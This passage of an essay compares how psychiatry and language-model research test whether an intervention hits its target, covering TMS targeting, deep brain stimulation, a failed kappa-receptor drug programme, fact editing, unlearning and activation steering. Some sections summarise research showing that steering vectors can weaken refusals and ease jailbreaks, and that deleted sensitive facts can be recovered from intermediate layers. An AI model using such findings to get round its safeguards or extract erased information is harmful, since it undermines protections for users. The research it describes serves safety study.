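A much smaller trial at Stanford had given a far more exciting result two years earlier. Cole and colleagues (2022), in *Stanford Neuromodulation Therapy (SNT)*, gave patients ten sessions a day for five days. They aimed at the part of the left prefrontal region whose activity was most opposed to that of the subgenual cingulate, an area deep in the brain that many studies have linked to sadness. Four weeks later, depression scores had fallen by 52.5% in the 14 patients who received real stimulation and by 11.1% in the 15 who received a sham. Cole and colleagues stopped the trial at a planned halfway check because the effect was so large. (Trials that stop for this reason tend to overestimate the effect, though a gap this wide is unlikely to be all luck.)

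The paper also reports that 79% of the treated patients went into remission, but this counts anyone who was in remission at at least one of five assessments. At the four-week assessment, 46% were in remission.

This result does not show how much targeting contributed, because the researchers had changed several things at once. Patients received 90,000 pulses in five days, whereas a standard course of the same type of stimulation delivers 18,000 in six weeks. The sham patients also had the coil over their personal target, so the comparison with sham measures the combined effect of real pulses at that dose, schedule and location. No analysis of the data could separate the effects of these factors. Cole and colleagues acknowledge this and call for trials of the protocol with and without the scan.

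Joseph Taylor and colleagues published such a trial in JAMA Psychiatry in June 2026. BBRF's *Accelerated TMS Guided by Individualized fMRI Connectivity Targeting Outperformed Conventional Targeting* (2026) describes the design. All 40 patients received 90,000 pulses over five days, with live navigation to keep the coil in place. The researchers found the target by measuring the scalp in half of the patients, and in the other half they used a 41-minute scan to find the prefrontal spot most strongly connected to a "convergent" depression circuit. They had derived this circuit from brain injuries that caused depression and stimulation sites that relieved it. Such injuries and sites are better evidence about causes than a scan showing that a region is active when people feel sad.

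A month after treatment, the median depression score had fallen by 24 points with the scan and 18 without it, according to HealthDay's *Individualized connectivity based targeting with accelerated TMS effective for depression* (2026). Mass General Brigham's *Personalized Brain Imaging May Improve Outcomes for Treatment-Resistant Depression* describes the difference in improvement as significant and reports response rates of 80% with the scan and 60% without it.

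| Trial | Comparison | What differed between the groups |
|---|---|---|
| Morriss and colleagues | Personal target against standard target | Location, pulse pattern and strength |
| Cole and colleagues | Real against sham stimulation, both at a personal target | Whether patients received any real pulses |
| BBRF's account of Taylor's trial | Personal target against scalp target | Location |

Taylor's trial is the best evidence so far that the choice of location matters, but that evidence isn't strong. Each group had 20 patients, and 16 responded in one group against 12 in the other (80% against 60%). A difference that large would arise by chance about 30% of the time (Fisher's exact test). The researchers estimate that scanning five patients produces one extra responder. But an approximate 95% confidence interval for the difference in response rates runs from −8 to 48 percentage points, so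 scanning two patients could be enough, or scanning could produce no extra responders. The trial ran at a single site, and three of the investigators have applied for a patent on related methods.

UTHealth Houston's *Personalized Brain Mapping Improves Accelerated TMS Outcomes* (2026) reports that half of the patients without a personal target were in remission after a month. In the Stanford trial, 46% of patients with a personal target were in remission at the same point, and 69% had responded. Comparing groups from different trials is risky, but a high dose at a spot found by measuring the scalp seems to provide much of the treatment's benefit.

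Larger trials should narrow this down. Syfrah, a website that reproduces trial registrations, lists a planned trial of 160 patients, randomised to accelerated stimulation with either scan-based or scalp-based targeting. *Individualised network connectivity-based targeting to improve outcomes of transcranial magnetic stimulation* (Raij, Komulainen and colleagues, 2025) describes another from Helsinki, with a more ordinary schedule of 20 to 25 sessions. An interim analysis suggested that 40 patients per group would be enough to detect a difference, but the team had not yet reported outcomes.

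More precise targeting does not always seem to help. In *Comparison of effectiveness of common targeting heuristics in repetitive transcranial magnetic stimulation*, Sakreida, Trapp and colleagues (2025) retrospectively compared 94 patients whose clinics had used cruder or more refined ways of measuring the scalp, and found no difference in outcome. The groups were small and not randomised, but if more refined measurement mattered much, some sign of it should have appeared. Any advantage of a brain scan probably comes from its information about connections rather than from hitting the same anatomical point more accurately.

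*Neuroimaging-Guided Transcranial Magnetic Stimulation for Obsessive-Compulsive Disorder* (Rodriguez Gaviria, Cuenca Cuevas and colleagues, 2026) pooled four trials of scan-guided stimulation and found no significant benefit over sham. Trials that based the target on each patient's connections tended to do better than those that used fixed coordinates, but all of them compared stimulation with sham, so they have the same problem as the Stanford trial.

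### When the electrode may have missed

Deep brain stimulation can reach places that magnetic pulses can't. Surgeons implant thin electrodes that deliver electrical pulses for as long as the device is on. The best-known target in depression is the subcallosal cingulate, in the same region that the Stanford team tried to reach indirectly from the surface. Brain scans had shown that the subcallosal cingulate becomes more active in sadness and that its activity changes in patients who respond to antidepressants. In small studies without a control group, about half of very ill patients responded within six months.

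The BROADEN trial then compared the treatment with a sham control. Holtzheimer and colleagues (2017), in *Subcallosal cingulate deep brain stimulation for treatment-resistant depression*, report that 90 patients had the operation. For the next six months the device was on in 60 of them and off in the other 30 (the sham group), and the patients did not know which group they were in. Patients counted as responders if their depression scores fell by at least 40%. The researchers had expected 40% of the active group and 18.5% of the sham group to respond, but 20% (12 of 60) and 17% (5 of 30) did. The trial was meant to include 201 patients but ended early, after an analysis of whether it still had a realistic chance of success.

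Supporters of the treatment replied that the electrodes had been put in the wrong place. In BROADEN, experts had used anatomical landmarks on each patient's scan to decide where the electrodes should go. Patricio Riva-Posse and colleagues at Emory University later argued that the right target is the point where four bundles of nerve fibres meet, and that its location varies slightly from person to person. They mapped the bundles in 11 patients before surgery. Emory University (2017) announced that eight had responded after six months and nine after a year. The six-month response rate was 73%, compared with 41% in earlier patients whose surgeons had relied on landmarks, according to *Initial Unilateral Exposure to Deep Brain Stimulation in Treatment-Resistant Depression Patients*.

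The explanation is plausible, but people can say that the electrode missed after almost any failed trial, and a trial of 11 patients who all knew they were receiving a new treatment is weak evidence. Three fewer responders would have brought the rate down to 45%. Widge, Malone and Dougherty (2018), in *Closing the Loop on Deep Brain Stimulation for Treatment-Resistant Depression*, pointed out that nobody outside the original group had replicated the effect, and that the close attention patients received there might account for some of it. A convincing test would randomise patients to targets chosen by landmarks or by fibre maps, which is hard to do with brain surgery. In obsessive-compulsive disorder, a similar idea led to models of which fibres to stimulate, and Widge, Zhang and colleagues (2022) gave their result in the title of their paper, *Patient-Specific Connectomic Models Correlate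 With, but Do Not Reliably Predict, Outcomes*.

Location may not have been the main problem anyway. Unadkat, Quevedo and colleagues (2024), in *Opportunities and challenges for the use of deep brain stimulation*, report that 49% of the BROADEN patients followed for two years had responded by then, after doctors gained more freedom to adjust the settings. There was no control group at that stage, so time and extra care could have contributed. Evidence from a different target, the ventral capsule and ventral striatum, also suggests that settings matter. There, the RECLAIM trial ended early, with 3 of 15 patients responding to active stimulation and 2 of 14 to sham. A Dutch trial of much the same area first spent a year finding the best settings for each of 25 patients, of whom ten responded. When the researchers secretly turned the devices off, those who had responded got worse. (The target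 itself came from luck. Doctors treating obsessive-compulsive disorder had noticed that their patients' mood improved first.)

Widge and colleagues want to use closed-loop stimulation, in which an implant measures a signal in the brain and adjusts the stimulation to bring that signal towards a healthy level. The treatment therefore depends on a mechanism from minute to minute, and the adjustments would be wasted effort if the signal had nothing to do with the illness.

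In 2021, Katherine Scangos and colleagues described an early attempt in one patient. Temporary electrodes in several regions showed that a fast rhythm in the patient's amygdala, a region involved in fear and other emotions, rose when symptoms were worse. Stimulating the ventral capsule and ventral striatum relieved the symptoms better than stimulating the amygdala, so the researchers implanted a device that detects the rhythm in the amygdala and then sends a few seconds of pulses to the ventral capsule and ventral striatum. The patient improved quickly. A single case can't show that timing the pulses this way helps more than constant stimulation would, but this one is a clear example of how a good place to measure an illness may not be the best place to treat it.

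### Tracing a fact through a network

In language models, researchers can test the relation between location and treatment thousands of times, without surgery. In 2022 Kevin Meng, David Bau and colleagues published *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, which introduced causal tracing, a way of finding where a model recalls a fact, and ROME, a method for editing facts.

Take the prompt "The Space Needle is in downtown", which a model should complete with "Seattle". Causal tracing works as follows:

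1. Run the model on the prompt and save all its activations.
2. Run it again, but add random noise to the numbers that represent "Space Needle". The model can no longer tell what the sentence is about, and the probability of "Seattle" drops.
3. Repeat the noisy run, but restore the saved activation at one word and one layer.
4. Record how far the probability of "Seattle" recovers, then do the same for every other word and layer.

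The effect of each restoration is

effect = P(Seattle | noise, activation restored) − P(Seattle | noise)

If the probability is 0.9 in the normal run, 0.1 with noise, and 0.6 when the researchers restore one activation, the effect is 0.5. That activation carries enough information to recover most of the lost probability.

Meng and colleagues averaged this over 1,000 facts in GPT-2 XL, a model with 48 layers. Noise lowered the probability of the right answer by 18.6 percentage points on average. Restoring activations just before the answer helped, as expected, because by then the model has nearly finished. More surprisingly, the effect had a second peak in the early-to-middle layers, at the last piece of the subject's name ("Needle" in this case), where restoring a single activation recovered as much as 8.7 points.

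Each layer has an attention part, which moves information between words, and a feed-forward part, which works on each word separately. At the subject's name, restoring the output of the feed-forward parts recovered up to 6.6 points, compared with 1.6 for attention. To get a clear signal, the researchers restored these outputs in about ten neighbouring layers at once, so the method doesn't identify a single layer. They concluded that the feed-forward parts of these layers look up facts about the subject.

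ROME therefore rewrites what one of these lookup layers returns for the subject, using the pattern the model computes at the end of the subject's name. Meng and colleagues tried the edit at many layers and words, and it worked best at the end of the subject's name in the middle layers, about where the tracing effects were large. When they reworded the prompt, the edited model still favoured the new answer over the old one about 96% of the time.

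This one paper seemed to contain the whole argument for mechanistic intervention. Researchers had located a mechanism, intervened on it, and got the change they wanted.

### Tracing did not predict where edits work

Peter Hase, Mohit Bansal and colleagues checked the link fact by fact in *Does Localization Inform Editing?* (2023). If tracing shows where to edit, then a fact with a strong tracing effect at layer 6 should be easier to change at layer 6 than a fact whose effect is strongest somewhere else. They traced many facts in GPT-J, a model with 28 layers, then edited each fact at different layers and measured success as

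score = (p_after − p_before) / (1 − p_before)

where p is the probability of the new answer. If an edit raises it from 2% to 51%, the score is 0.49 / 0.98 = 0.5, half of the possible improvement.

The tracing effect had almost no relation to the score. At the layer people usually edited in this model, the correlation was slightly negative. The choice of layer alone explained 94.7% of the variation in ROME's success, and adding the tracing effect raised this to 94.8%. Hase and colleagues found similar results with other editing methods, including ordinary fine-tuning of a single layer, and when they scored edits on reworded prompts.

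It is partly true that ROME nearly always succeeds at its usual layer, leaving little variation in success for tracing to explain. Even so, tracing adds little as a guide to where to edit, because an editor who always used the same good layer would do about as well as one who traced every fact first, with much less computation.

Hase and colleagues also tried other goals, such as erasing a fact or strengthening it. Tracing helped noticeably with only one, training the model to give the right answer even when noise hides the subject, which is close to what tracing itself measures. Even there, the tracing effect added only about three percentage points to the variation explained, far less than the choice of layer did.

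The two papers are compatible. Meng and colleagues showed that tracing, averaged over many facts, points to roughly the region where edits work. Hase and colleagues showed that tracing an individual fact adds nothing useful to that. BRIGhTMIND's result, taken at face value, follows the same pattern. The left prefrontal cortex is a reasonable place to stimulate in most patients, and using a scan of each patient's insula connections to choose the target did not improve on it.

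### Overriding a fact and erasing it

A simple calculation shows how a fact can be in one place and an edit can work in another. Each layer of a language model adds its output to a running total, and the model's answer depends on the final total. Suppose that only layers 6 and 9 matter, and that a positive final total means "Seattle" and a negative one means "Paris".

| | Layer 6 adds | Total after layer 6 | Layer 9 adds | Final total | Answer |
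|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | +4 | +4 | 0 | +4 | Seattle |
| Edit at layer 6 | −4 | −4 | 0 | −4 | Paris |
| Edit at layer 9 | +4 | +4 | −8 | −4 | Paris |

Tracing the original model would correctly show that layer 6 supplies the fact. Yet an edit at layer 9 changes the answer just as well, because it only has to outweigh what layer 6 contributed. Hase and colleagues offer essentially this explanation. Tracing finds where information is stored, and an editor wants to know where a change can override it. (Real layers also react to what earlier layers have done, so the sums are never this tidy.)

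The models in the last two rows give the same answer but differ internally. After the edit at layer 9, anyone who reads the running total halfway through will still find "Seattle". This may not matter to a developer who only wants to update the name of a chief executive, but it matters a great deal if the fact is someone's home address or a step in making a weapon.

Vaidehi Patil, Hase and Bansal tested this in *Can Sensitive Information Be Deleted From LLMs?* (2023). They used editing methods such as ROME to delete facts from GPT-J, then tried to recover them, in some attacks by reading candidate answers from the intermediate layers. They succeeded up to 38% of the time. ROME had edited near the traced location, so editing in roughly the right region doesn't guarantee erasure either, particularly when the method only optimises the final answer.

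Knowing the mechanism has helped more when the goal was to remove information permanently. *Mechanistic Unlearning* (2024), by Phillip Guo, Aaquib Syed and colleagues, compared ways of choosing which parts of a model to train. One task was to make models forget which sport certain athletes play. Some methods selected the parts that most affected the final answer, much as causal tracing does. Another method selected the layers where the model looks up the fact, which is where an athlete's sport first becomes readable from the activations at the athlete's name. The researchers then trained only the selected parts to forget.

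Training the lookup layers made forgetting more robust. The models were less likely to give the sport when the question came in a different format, such as multiple choice, and brief retraining was less effective at restoring the knowledge. Forgetting was less robust when the parts to train were chosen by their effect on the answer. This suggests that causal tracing may have been a poor test of the premise, because it finds places that can restore an output, which need not be where the model looks up the fact.

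Yihuai Hong and colleagues reached a similar conclusion in 2024 by studying individual columns of weights that each seemed to hold knowledge of one concept. Standard unlearning methods changed the models' answers but barely changed these weights. When the researchers damaged the weights directly, the models lost the knowledge, and it became harder to extract with deceptive prompts.

Some evidence also counts against localization. In *Does Localization Inform Unlearning?* (2025), Hwiyeong Lee and colleagues tested in controlled experiments whether unlearning has to change the particular parameters that hold the knowledge, and found that no single set of parameters was required. In *Does Editing Provide Evidence for Localization?* (2025), Zihao Wang and Victor Veitch studied attention heads that earlier work had linked to truthful answers. When they calculated the best possible edit for each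 location, editing randomly chosen heads could make a model about as truthful as editing the linked heads. A successful edit therefore doesn't show that the researchers found the right place, just as a patient's recovery doesn't show that the coil was over the right circuit.

These results conflict less than they seem to, because an answer can be changed from many places in a network, and measuring only the answer will usually show that location makes little difference. Guo and colleagues found the advantage when they reworded the questions and tried to reverse the change. But they studied simple facts about athletes and similar material, for which researchers already understood the lookup step fairly well. Nobody understands as well where a model stores a tendency such as flattery, or whether it has a single location.

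## Changing the target without changing anything else

After finding the right target, researchers still need a tool that changes it and leaves most other things alone. To check a tool, they need to know whether the target changed, whether the behaviour changed because the target did, and what else changed. Many studies cover only one of these. If symptoms don't improve in a drug trial that measures nothing else, researchers can't tell whether the theory was wrong or the drug never reached its target. Similarly, researchers who measure only flattery in a steering experiment won't notice if the model also gets worse at arithmetic.

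Psychiatrists use the term "target engagement" for evidence that a treatment changed the process it was aimed at. One group of drugs shows how useful this evidence is. Researchers first checked that a drug of this kind changed the brain as intended, and companies then tried such drugs on well over a thousand patients.

### A drug that passed its brain test

The US National Institute of Mental Health set up a programme of "fast-fail" trials because companies were losing a lot of money on large trials of psychiatric drugs that didn't work. Researchers would first run a small trial to see whether a drug changed the intended brain process, and would stop if it didn't. If it did and a large trial still failed, the failure would count against the theory rather than the dose.

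The first full test of this approach was about anhedonia. Stimulating the kappa-opioid receptor lowers mood and reduces dopamine release in the ventral striatum, a region that responds to the prospect of reward. Blocking the receptor should do the opposite. Scans had shown that 10 mg a day of a drug now called aticaprant blocks the receptor thoroughly.

In *A randomized proof-of-mechanism trial applying the 'fast-fail' approach* (Krystal, Pizzagalli and colleagues, 2020), 45 people with anhedonia took the drug and 44 took a placebo for eight weeks. Before and after treatment, they lay in a scanner and tried to press a button quickly whenever a red square flashed. A shape shown before the square indicated whether they could win money, lose money or neither. The main outcome was the ventral striatum's response to a possible win.

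| Measure after eight weeks | Difference between drug and placebo (in standard deviations) |
|---|---|
| Striatal response to a possible win | 0.58 |
| Striatal response to a possible loss | 1.12 |
| Pleasure questionnaire | 0.44 |
| Depression rating | 0.09 |
| Anxiety rating | 0.09 (in favour of placebo) |

The drug passed, which was enough under the programme's rules to justify larger trials. But most of the difference in the main outcome came from a decline in the placebo group, whose response to a possible win roughly halved, while the drug group's response rose only slightly. People seem to respond less to the prospect of winning when they repeat the task, so the drug may have prevented this decline more than it strengthened the response. The drug also had its largest effect on the response to a possible loss, which is unexpected for a treatment specific to reward. Krystal and colleagues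 suggest that the striatum responds to anything that matters to the person, and that anhedonia may be a loss of this wider sense that things matter. *Selective KOR antagonist alters functional patch sizes in individualized brain system* (Fung, Potash and colleagues, 2025), a later analysis of the same trial, reports that the drug also changed the sizes of functional areas in participants' individual brain maps.

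It's also unclear whether people felt more pleasure because of the change in the striatum. The two changes had a correlation of only 0.2. If drug a changes the brain measure by 0.58 standard deviations, and each standard deviation of brain change goes with 0.2 of improvement, then the improvement that passes through the brain measure is roughly

0.58 × 0.2 ≈ 0.12

or about a quarter of the 0.44 on the questionnaire. Noise in the scans could hide a larger share, and a correlation between two changes doesn't prove that one caused the other. The questionnaire result was itself fragile. It was significant on a one-sided test (p = 0.03), but would have missed the usual threshold on a two-sided one.

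### What happened in the large trials

The drug's owner, Johnson & Johnson, next added aticaprant to the treatment of patients whose antidepressants had not helped enough. Schmidt, Kezic and colleagues (2024) report on 169 of them in *Efficacy and safety of aticaprant, a kappa receptor antagonist*. In the main analysis, depression scores fell 2.1 points more with the drug than with placebo on a 60-point scale. The researchers had chosen a lenient significance threshold, a one-sided p of 0.20, to avoid missing a promising drug in a modest sample. The drug's advantage was 3.2 points in patients with more anhedonia and 0.6 in those with less. The theory had predicted this difference, and anhedonia looked like a prescriptive marker.

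The large trials therefore focused on patients with moderate to severe anhedonia. Each trial's results are in a separate entry in the EU Clinical Trials Register (2025; 2025). The company Neumora tested another kappa receptor blocker, navacaprant, as a standalone treatment for depression. The table shows how far depression scores fell after six weeks, on the same 60-point scale.

| Trial | People in the main comparison | Fall with drug | Fall with placebo |
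|---|---|---|---|
| Aticaprant, first | 313 | 12.3 | 11.4 |
| Aticaprant, second | 313 | 10.0 | 9.4 |
| Navacaprant, first | 383 | 12.5 | 12.5 |
| Navacaprant, second | 430 | 12.2 | 12.0 |
| Navacaprant, third | 422 | 10.1 | 10.8 |

None of the differences was significant. Pooling the two aticaprant trials gives an advantage over placebo of about 0.7 points, with a 95% confidence interval from 2.4 points better to 1.0 worse. The interval excludes the 3.2-point advantage that Schmidt and colleagues had found in similar patients. Johnson & Johnson (2025) ended the depression programme that March because of "insufficient efficacy".

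After navacaprant's first failure (Psychiatric Times, 2025), a Neumora executive said the results didn't fit the rest of the evidence for the mechanism. According to Fierce Biotech's *J&J fails to ace Ventura, stopping phase 3 depression program*, the company had pointed to the earlier aticaprant trial as a sign that its own result might be an anomaly. Neumora then changed how it ran the two remaining trials. Neumora Therapeutics (2026) announced in June that both had failed. Among the 426 patients who joined after the changes, the drug and placebo groups both improved by 12.1 points. The company has stopped developing the drug.

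By the logic of the fast-fail programme, these failures count against the theory that blocking this receptor relieves depression. Too low a dose is unlikely to explain them. In the first large aticaprant trial, 12% of patients on the drug reported itching, compared with 2% on placebo. Doctors treat itching with drugs that stimulate kappa receptors, so a drug that blocks them might well cause it. The itching probably means that aticaprant was reaching kappa receptors, though perhaps not the ones that matter for mood.

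The 2020 trial found a benefit for pleasure and none for depression, but the large trials that followed had depression as their main outcome. That may have been the wrong outcome to test. According to *Research agenda to advance anhedonia assessment, understanding and treatment*, an expert report from August 2026, most depression trials measure anhedonia crudely and treat it as secondary. Still, the large trials did include pleasure questionnaires. On a 68-point scale, patients taking aticaprant improved by 1.5 points more than the placebo group in one trial and 0.6 in the other. Navacaprant's first trial also missed its target for pleasure, as RTTNews' *Neumora Shares Plunge As Navacaprant Misses Key Endpoints* reports. If the drugs help with anhedonia at all, the effect is probably small.

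The brain test itself may have been misleading, which would be a more awkward explanation. A single trial of 89 people, in which most of the difference between groups came from changes in the placebo group, may have overstated the drug's effect on the striatum. Even if it didn't, the striatal response may be a poor stand-in for whatever produces pleasure. *Emerging Medications for Treatment-Resistant Depression* describes the reverse case, in which the drug ezogabine improved anhedonia without significantly changing the same brain measure. Krystal and colleagues had acknowledged that there was not yet a known case of the fast-fail approach working. Its first full trial led to a large programme that took a long time to fail.

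### Stimulating one circuit and changing two

A magnetic pulse over the part of the brain that controls movement makes a muscle twitch, so the doctor knows at once that the pulse has reached its target. A pulse aimed at a circuit for sadness produces no comparable sign, so researchers usually scan patients before and after a course of treatment and look for a change in functional connectivity, which is how closely the activity of different regions rises and falls together.

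A change of this kind could come from stimulation regardless of its target, or from time passing. *Target Engagement in a Head-to-head Clinical Trial of Dysphoric versus Anxiosomatic TMS* (Baldi, Lin and colleagues, 2025) offers a better check because it analysed a trial with two targets. Stimulation was aimed at a circuit that earlier work had linked to sadness and anhedonia in some patients, and at a circuit that it had linked to worry, irritability and insomnia in others. If the tool is selective, each circuit should change more in the patients whose treatment targeted it.

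Of the 40 patients in the trial, 29 had both scans. Connectivity fell in both circuits, and in the sadness circuit it fell by about the same amount whichever target was stimulated. The worry circuit seemed to change more in patients who received stimulation there (p = 0.02), but those patients started with higher connectivity, and high values tended to fall further. After adjustment for starting values, the difference was no longer statistically significant (p = 0.54).

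The changes in connectivity also did not track improvement. The correlation was 0.13 for the sadness circuit and depression, and 0.03 for the worry circuit and anxiety. With 29 patients, the study could reliably detect only correlations of about 0.5 or more, so it may have missed a moderate relationship.

The choice of target still seemed to matter. In the full trial both targets relieved depression about equally, but the worry target relieved anxiety more. Anxiety also improved more in patients whose stimulated spot was more strongly connected to the worry circuit before treatment (r = 0.45). Connectivity scans may be a bad measure of what the pulses do, but then there is no direct evidence that the pulses did what the theory requires. It's also unclear from these measurements which circuit was responsible, because a spot with strong links to one nearly always had weak links to the other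 (r = −0.93). Anxiety may have improved because the pulses reached the worry circuit or because they avoided the sadness circuit.

### Changing what people learn

Some of the best evidence of selective change comes from talking therapy, even though it may seem a less precise tool than a drug or a magnetic coil. Therapists combine several techniques, and computational psychiatrists can test each one separately to see which parameters it changes.

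In *Different components of cognitive-behavioral therapy affect specific cognitive mechanisms* (2024), Agnes Norbury, Quentin Huys and colleagues tested two short therapy exercises in a series of randomised experiments. Some participants practised setting goals, which therapists use to get depressed people active again. Afterwards, effort put them off less when they were deciding whether to work for a reward. Others practised questioning their negative interpretations, and became less likely to blame themselves for unpleasant everyday events. Neither exercise had the other's effect. This rules out many general explanations, such as participants trying harder after any kind of attention, because those would have changed both measures. But the exercises were brief, and the experiments don't show that changing either measure helps depressed patients get better.

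Another 2024 experiment, *A core component of psychological therapy causes adaptive changes in computational learning mechanisms* by Quentin Dercon, Camilla Nord and colleagues, tested a technique that changed two parameters rather than one. Its 935 online participants chose between symbols that were rewarded at different rates, and about half of them learned to "take a step back" from their feelings about each result. This half chose better than the rest. In a learning model fitted to the choices, they had a higher β (more consistent choices) and a learning rate from losses about 19% higher. The rise in β could equally be a rise in sensitivity to reward. A therapist might not have guessed that learning faster from losses would help, because it sounds more like a symptom.

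A change in behaviour can also conceal how little has changed underneath. In exposure therapy, a person with a phobia repeatedly faces what they fear and nothing bad happens. Berwian, Hitchcock and colleagues (2025), in *Using computational models of learning to advance cognitive behavioral therapy*, describe two things the person might learn. They may revise the old expectation of harm, or they may decide that the therapy room is a different sort of situation, in which the old expectation doesn't apply. In practice people do some of each, depending on how likely they think it is that the old situation is in effect. If that probability is p, the expected harm F in the old situation changes after each safe encounter by

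F ← F + αp(0 − F)

Two patients each start with a fear of F = 1 and have ten safe encounters, with α = 0.3. One treats the therapy room as the old situation (p = 1), while the other thinks it is probably a new and safe one (p = 0.2). The fear each patient feels in the room is p × F.

| | Treats the room as the old situation | Thinks the room is probably different |
|---|---|---|
| Fear in the room at first | 1.00 | 0.20 |
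| Fear in the room after ten encounters | 0.03 | 0.11 |
| Fear if the old situation clearly returns | 0.03 | 0.54 |

Both patients are fairly calm at the end of treatment, and the second gets there much faster. But more than half of the second patient's old fear is intact and comes back outside the clinic. The language model edited at layer 9 had the same problem. It answered "Paris", but "Seattle" was still in its activations. Berwian and colleagues present their account as a source of hypotheses to test, and don't want therapists to change their practice because of it yet.

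Models like this let researchers try out changes to a therapy before involving any patients. A dismantling study normally compares a full therapy with versions that lack one component, which takes many patients and a lot of time. *Improving treatments for mental disorders using computational models* (2025) simulated one using a model of panic disorder. It identified a common reason for treatment to fail and a revised protocol that avoids it. The revision would improve the outcome for 10% of patients "if the model is accurate", and only a trial with real patients can show whether it is.

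A trial at Princeton University is testing whether measures of learning can predict which self-help technique will work for whom. In *Protocol for a randomized trial to predict the efficacy*, Ding, Chiu and colleagues (2026) plan to recruit at least 1,500 adults with symptoms of depression. Participants do learning and decision tasks, then spend five weeks on an online self-help course in either behavioural activation (doing more rewarding things) or cognitive restructuring (questioning negative thoughts). The researchers expect activation to work best for people who enjoy activities normally but beforehand underestimate how much they will enjoy them or overestimate the effort.

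The design avoids the main weaknesses of SMART-D, the small trial that tried to match patients to antidepressants. Everyone has an equal chance of either course, whatever their test results. The researchers will set aside a random third of participants and publish their predictions before looking at that third. Enrolment began in January 2024, but there are no results yet. A success would show that the measures help choose a technique. The researchers would also need to retest people after treatment to show that the technique works by changing what the tasks measure.

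The parameters in these experiments may be the wrong targets. In *What's the Goal?*, Migó and Treadway (2026) point out that behavioural activation depends on patients learning from reward, so its success suggests that many of them can do so normally. They think the problem is often the goals people pursue. A perfectionist who resolves to exercise for two hours every morning will fail, correctly learn that effort doesn't pay off, and give up. Raising this person's learning rate would only make them give up sooner. Migó and Treadway offer an argument rather than experimental evidence, but it might explain why studies of basic learning in depression keep producing conflicting results.

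### Side effects of steering

Developers can check much more easily than psychiatrists whether the target changed. When they add a vector to a model's activations, they know exactly what they added. The side effects are harder to predict, because the model uses the same activations for everything else it does.

The steering strength α matters a great deal. Suppose a model's activation x has length 10, and the steering vector v has length 2 and is perpendicular to x. The table shows how x changes when a researcher adds αv to it.

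| Strength α | Length of the new activation | Change in direction |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10.2 | 11° |
| 5 | 14.1 | 45° |
| 10 | 22.4 | 63° |

Adding a steering vector at low strength keeps the activations that later layers receive close to normal. At high strength, those activations are unlike any that occurred in training, and the model may repeat itself or write nonsense. Even at low strength, a vector for flattery that points partly in the direction of another trait, such as agreeableness, will change both traits.

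An early test of this was Anthropic's *Evaluating Feature Steering* (October 2024), by Esin Durmus, Alex Tamkin and colleagues. They steered Claude 3 Sonnet with 29 features related to social bias and political views. Within a moderate range of strengths, they could change the model's answers with little harm to its scores on general tests, but beyond that range the scores dropped. The features' labels did not reliably predict their effects. For example, a feature for awareness of gender bias also changed the model's bias about age. The most useful feature they found, one for neutrality, reduced nine kinds of bias at once, a welcome result that doesn't show the steering was precise.

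Later evaluations covered more kinds of behaviour and found more side effects. *SteeringSafety* (2025) tested several steering methods on three small open models with 17 datasets. All the methods changed behaviours other than the intended one, and steering against made-up facts could shift a model's political views. In *Persona Vectors* (2025), Runjin Chen and colleagues reduced traits such as flattery by steering a finished model, but its score on a general knowledge test also fell as they increased the strength. (Steering during training did less damage.)

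The effects on safety are more worrying. *The Rogue Scalpel* (2025) reports that adding even a random vector could make models comply with harmful requests that they normally refuse. *Steering Externalities* (2026) reports that vectors built from harmless examples, such as ones that make a model follow instructions or stick to a format, made models easier to jailbreak. Many disturbances seem to weaken refusal, a bit like the way sedatives can impair balance. If so, a developer who steers a model to be more concise should test its refusals again, even though conciseness has nothing to do with harm.

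Averages can also hide failures. Daniel Tan and colleagues found in *Analyzing the Generalization and Reliability of Steering Vectors* (2024) that for some behaviours, steering had the opposite of the intended effect on nearly half of the inputs. A drug that helped a small majority of patients and harmed the rest could likewise look mildly effective in a trial.

Most of these studies used small models, and the damage may be less in larger ones. Developers can also limit the damage by steering only when a particular internal signal appears, as in the rule that restores refusal when a model detects harm. Similarly, some implants stimulate the brain only when they detect a warning rhythm. Steering and stimulation have no side effects while they are off.

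### Edits that change too little or too much

After an editor moves the Space Needle to Paris, the model should also say that it stands in France and that a visitor could walk from there to the Louvre. Zexuan Zhong, Danqi Chen and colleagues tested such consequences in *MQuAKE* (2023). Edited models usually gave the new fact when asked for it directly, but did very badly on questions that combined it with another fact. In *Evaluating the Ripple Effects of Knowledge Editing in Language Models*, from the same year, Roi Cohen, Mor Geva and colleagues tested about 5,000 edits and also found that the methods often failed to change related facts consistently. (Simply stating the new fact in the prompt did better.)

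The goal of changing one fact and nothing else is slightly incoherent, because some other facts ought to change with it. A perfectly local edit leaves the model contradicting itself. Therapy can also be too narrow, as when someone learns that one particular dog is harmless but remains afraid of all the others.

Edits can also spread where they shouldn't, because a rank-one edit disturbs every fact whose key overlaps with the edited one. For one edit this may be negligible, but the changes accumulate. If an unrelated fact overlaps with each edited one by about 0.05, sometimes positively and sometimes negatively, the typical disturbance after n edits of similar size is

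0.05 × √n

After 400 edits this equals 1, so the unrelated fact has changed as much as if someone had edited it on purpose.

Wanli Yang and colleagues showed in *The Butterfly Effect of Model Editing* (2024) that a single edit with ROME could leave a model unable to produce sensible text. In *Rebuilding ROME* (2024), Akshat Gupta and colleagues traced these collapses to an inconsistency in the published code, which computed the key in two different ways. Correcting this stopped single edits from wrecking the model. Because the fault was in the code, the collapses are weak evidence against the idea that such small edits can be safe.

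A more recent method, *AlphaEdit* (2024), builds the protection into the mathematics. The editor collects the keys of facts that should stay the same in a matrix K₀ and allows only changes Δ for which ΔK₀ = 0. Then

(W + Δ)K₀ = WK₀

and the outputs for those keys can't change at that layer. This helps with edits that spread too far, but it doesn't by itself put the Space Needle in France.

### When the rest of the system compensates

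Disabling part of a model can understate what that part does, because other parts may take over. Kevin Wang and colleagues saw this in *Interpretability in the Wild* (2022), when they studied how GPT-2 completes sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to". They disabled the attention heads, small units within the model, that copy "Mary" to the end. The model's preference for the right name fell by only about 5%, because other heads that had been doing little began to copy the name instead.

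In *The Hydra Effect* (2023), Tom McGrath and colleagues reported similar compensation between whole layers. The effect appeared even in models trained without randomly switching off parts of the network, a common practice that would encourage backups to develop.

A network can compensate without having a backup. Suppose part A adds 4 to the score of the right answer and part B adds 1. A later part then subtracts half the total, which keeps the model from being overconfident.

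| | A adds | B adds | Later part subtracts | Final score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | 4 | 1 | 2.5 | 2.5 |
| A removed | 0 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

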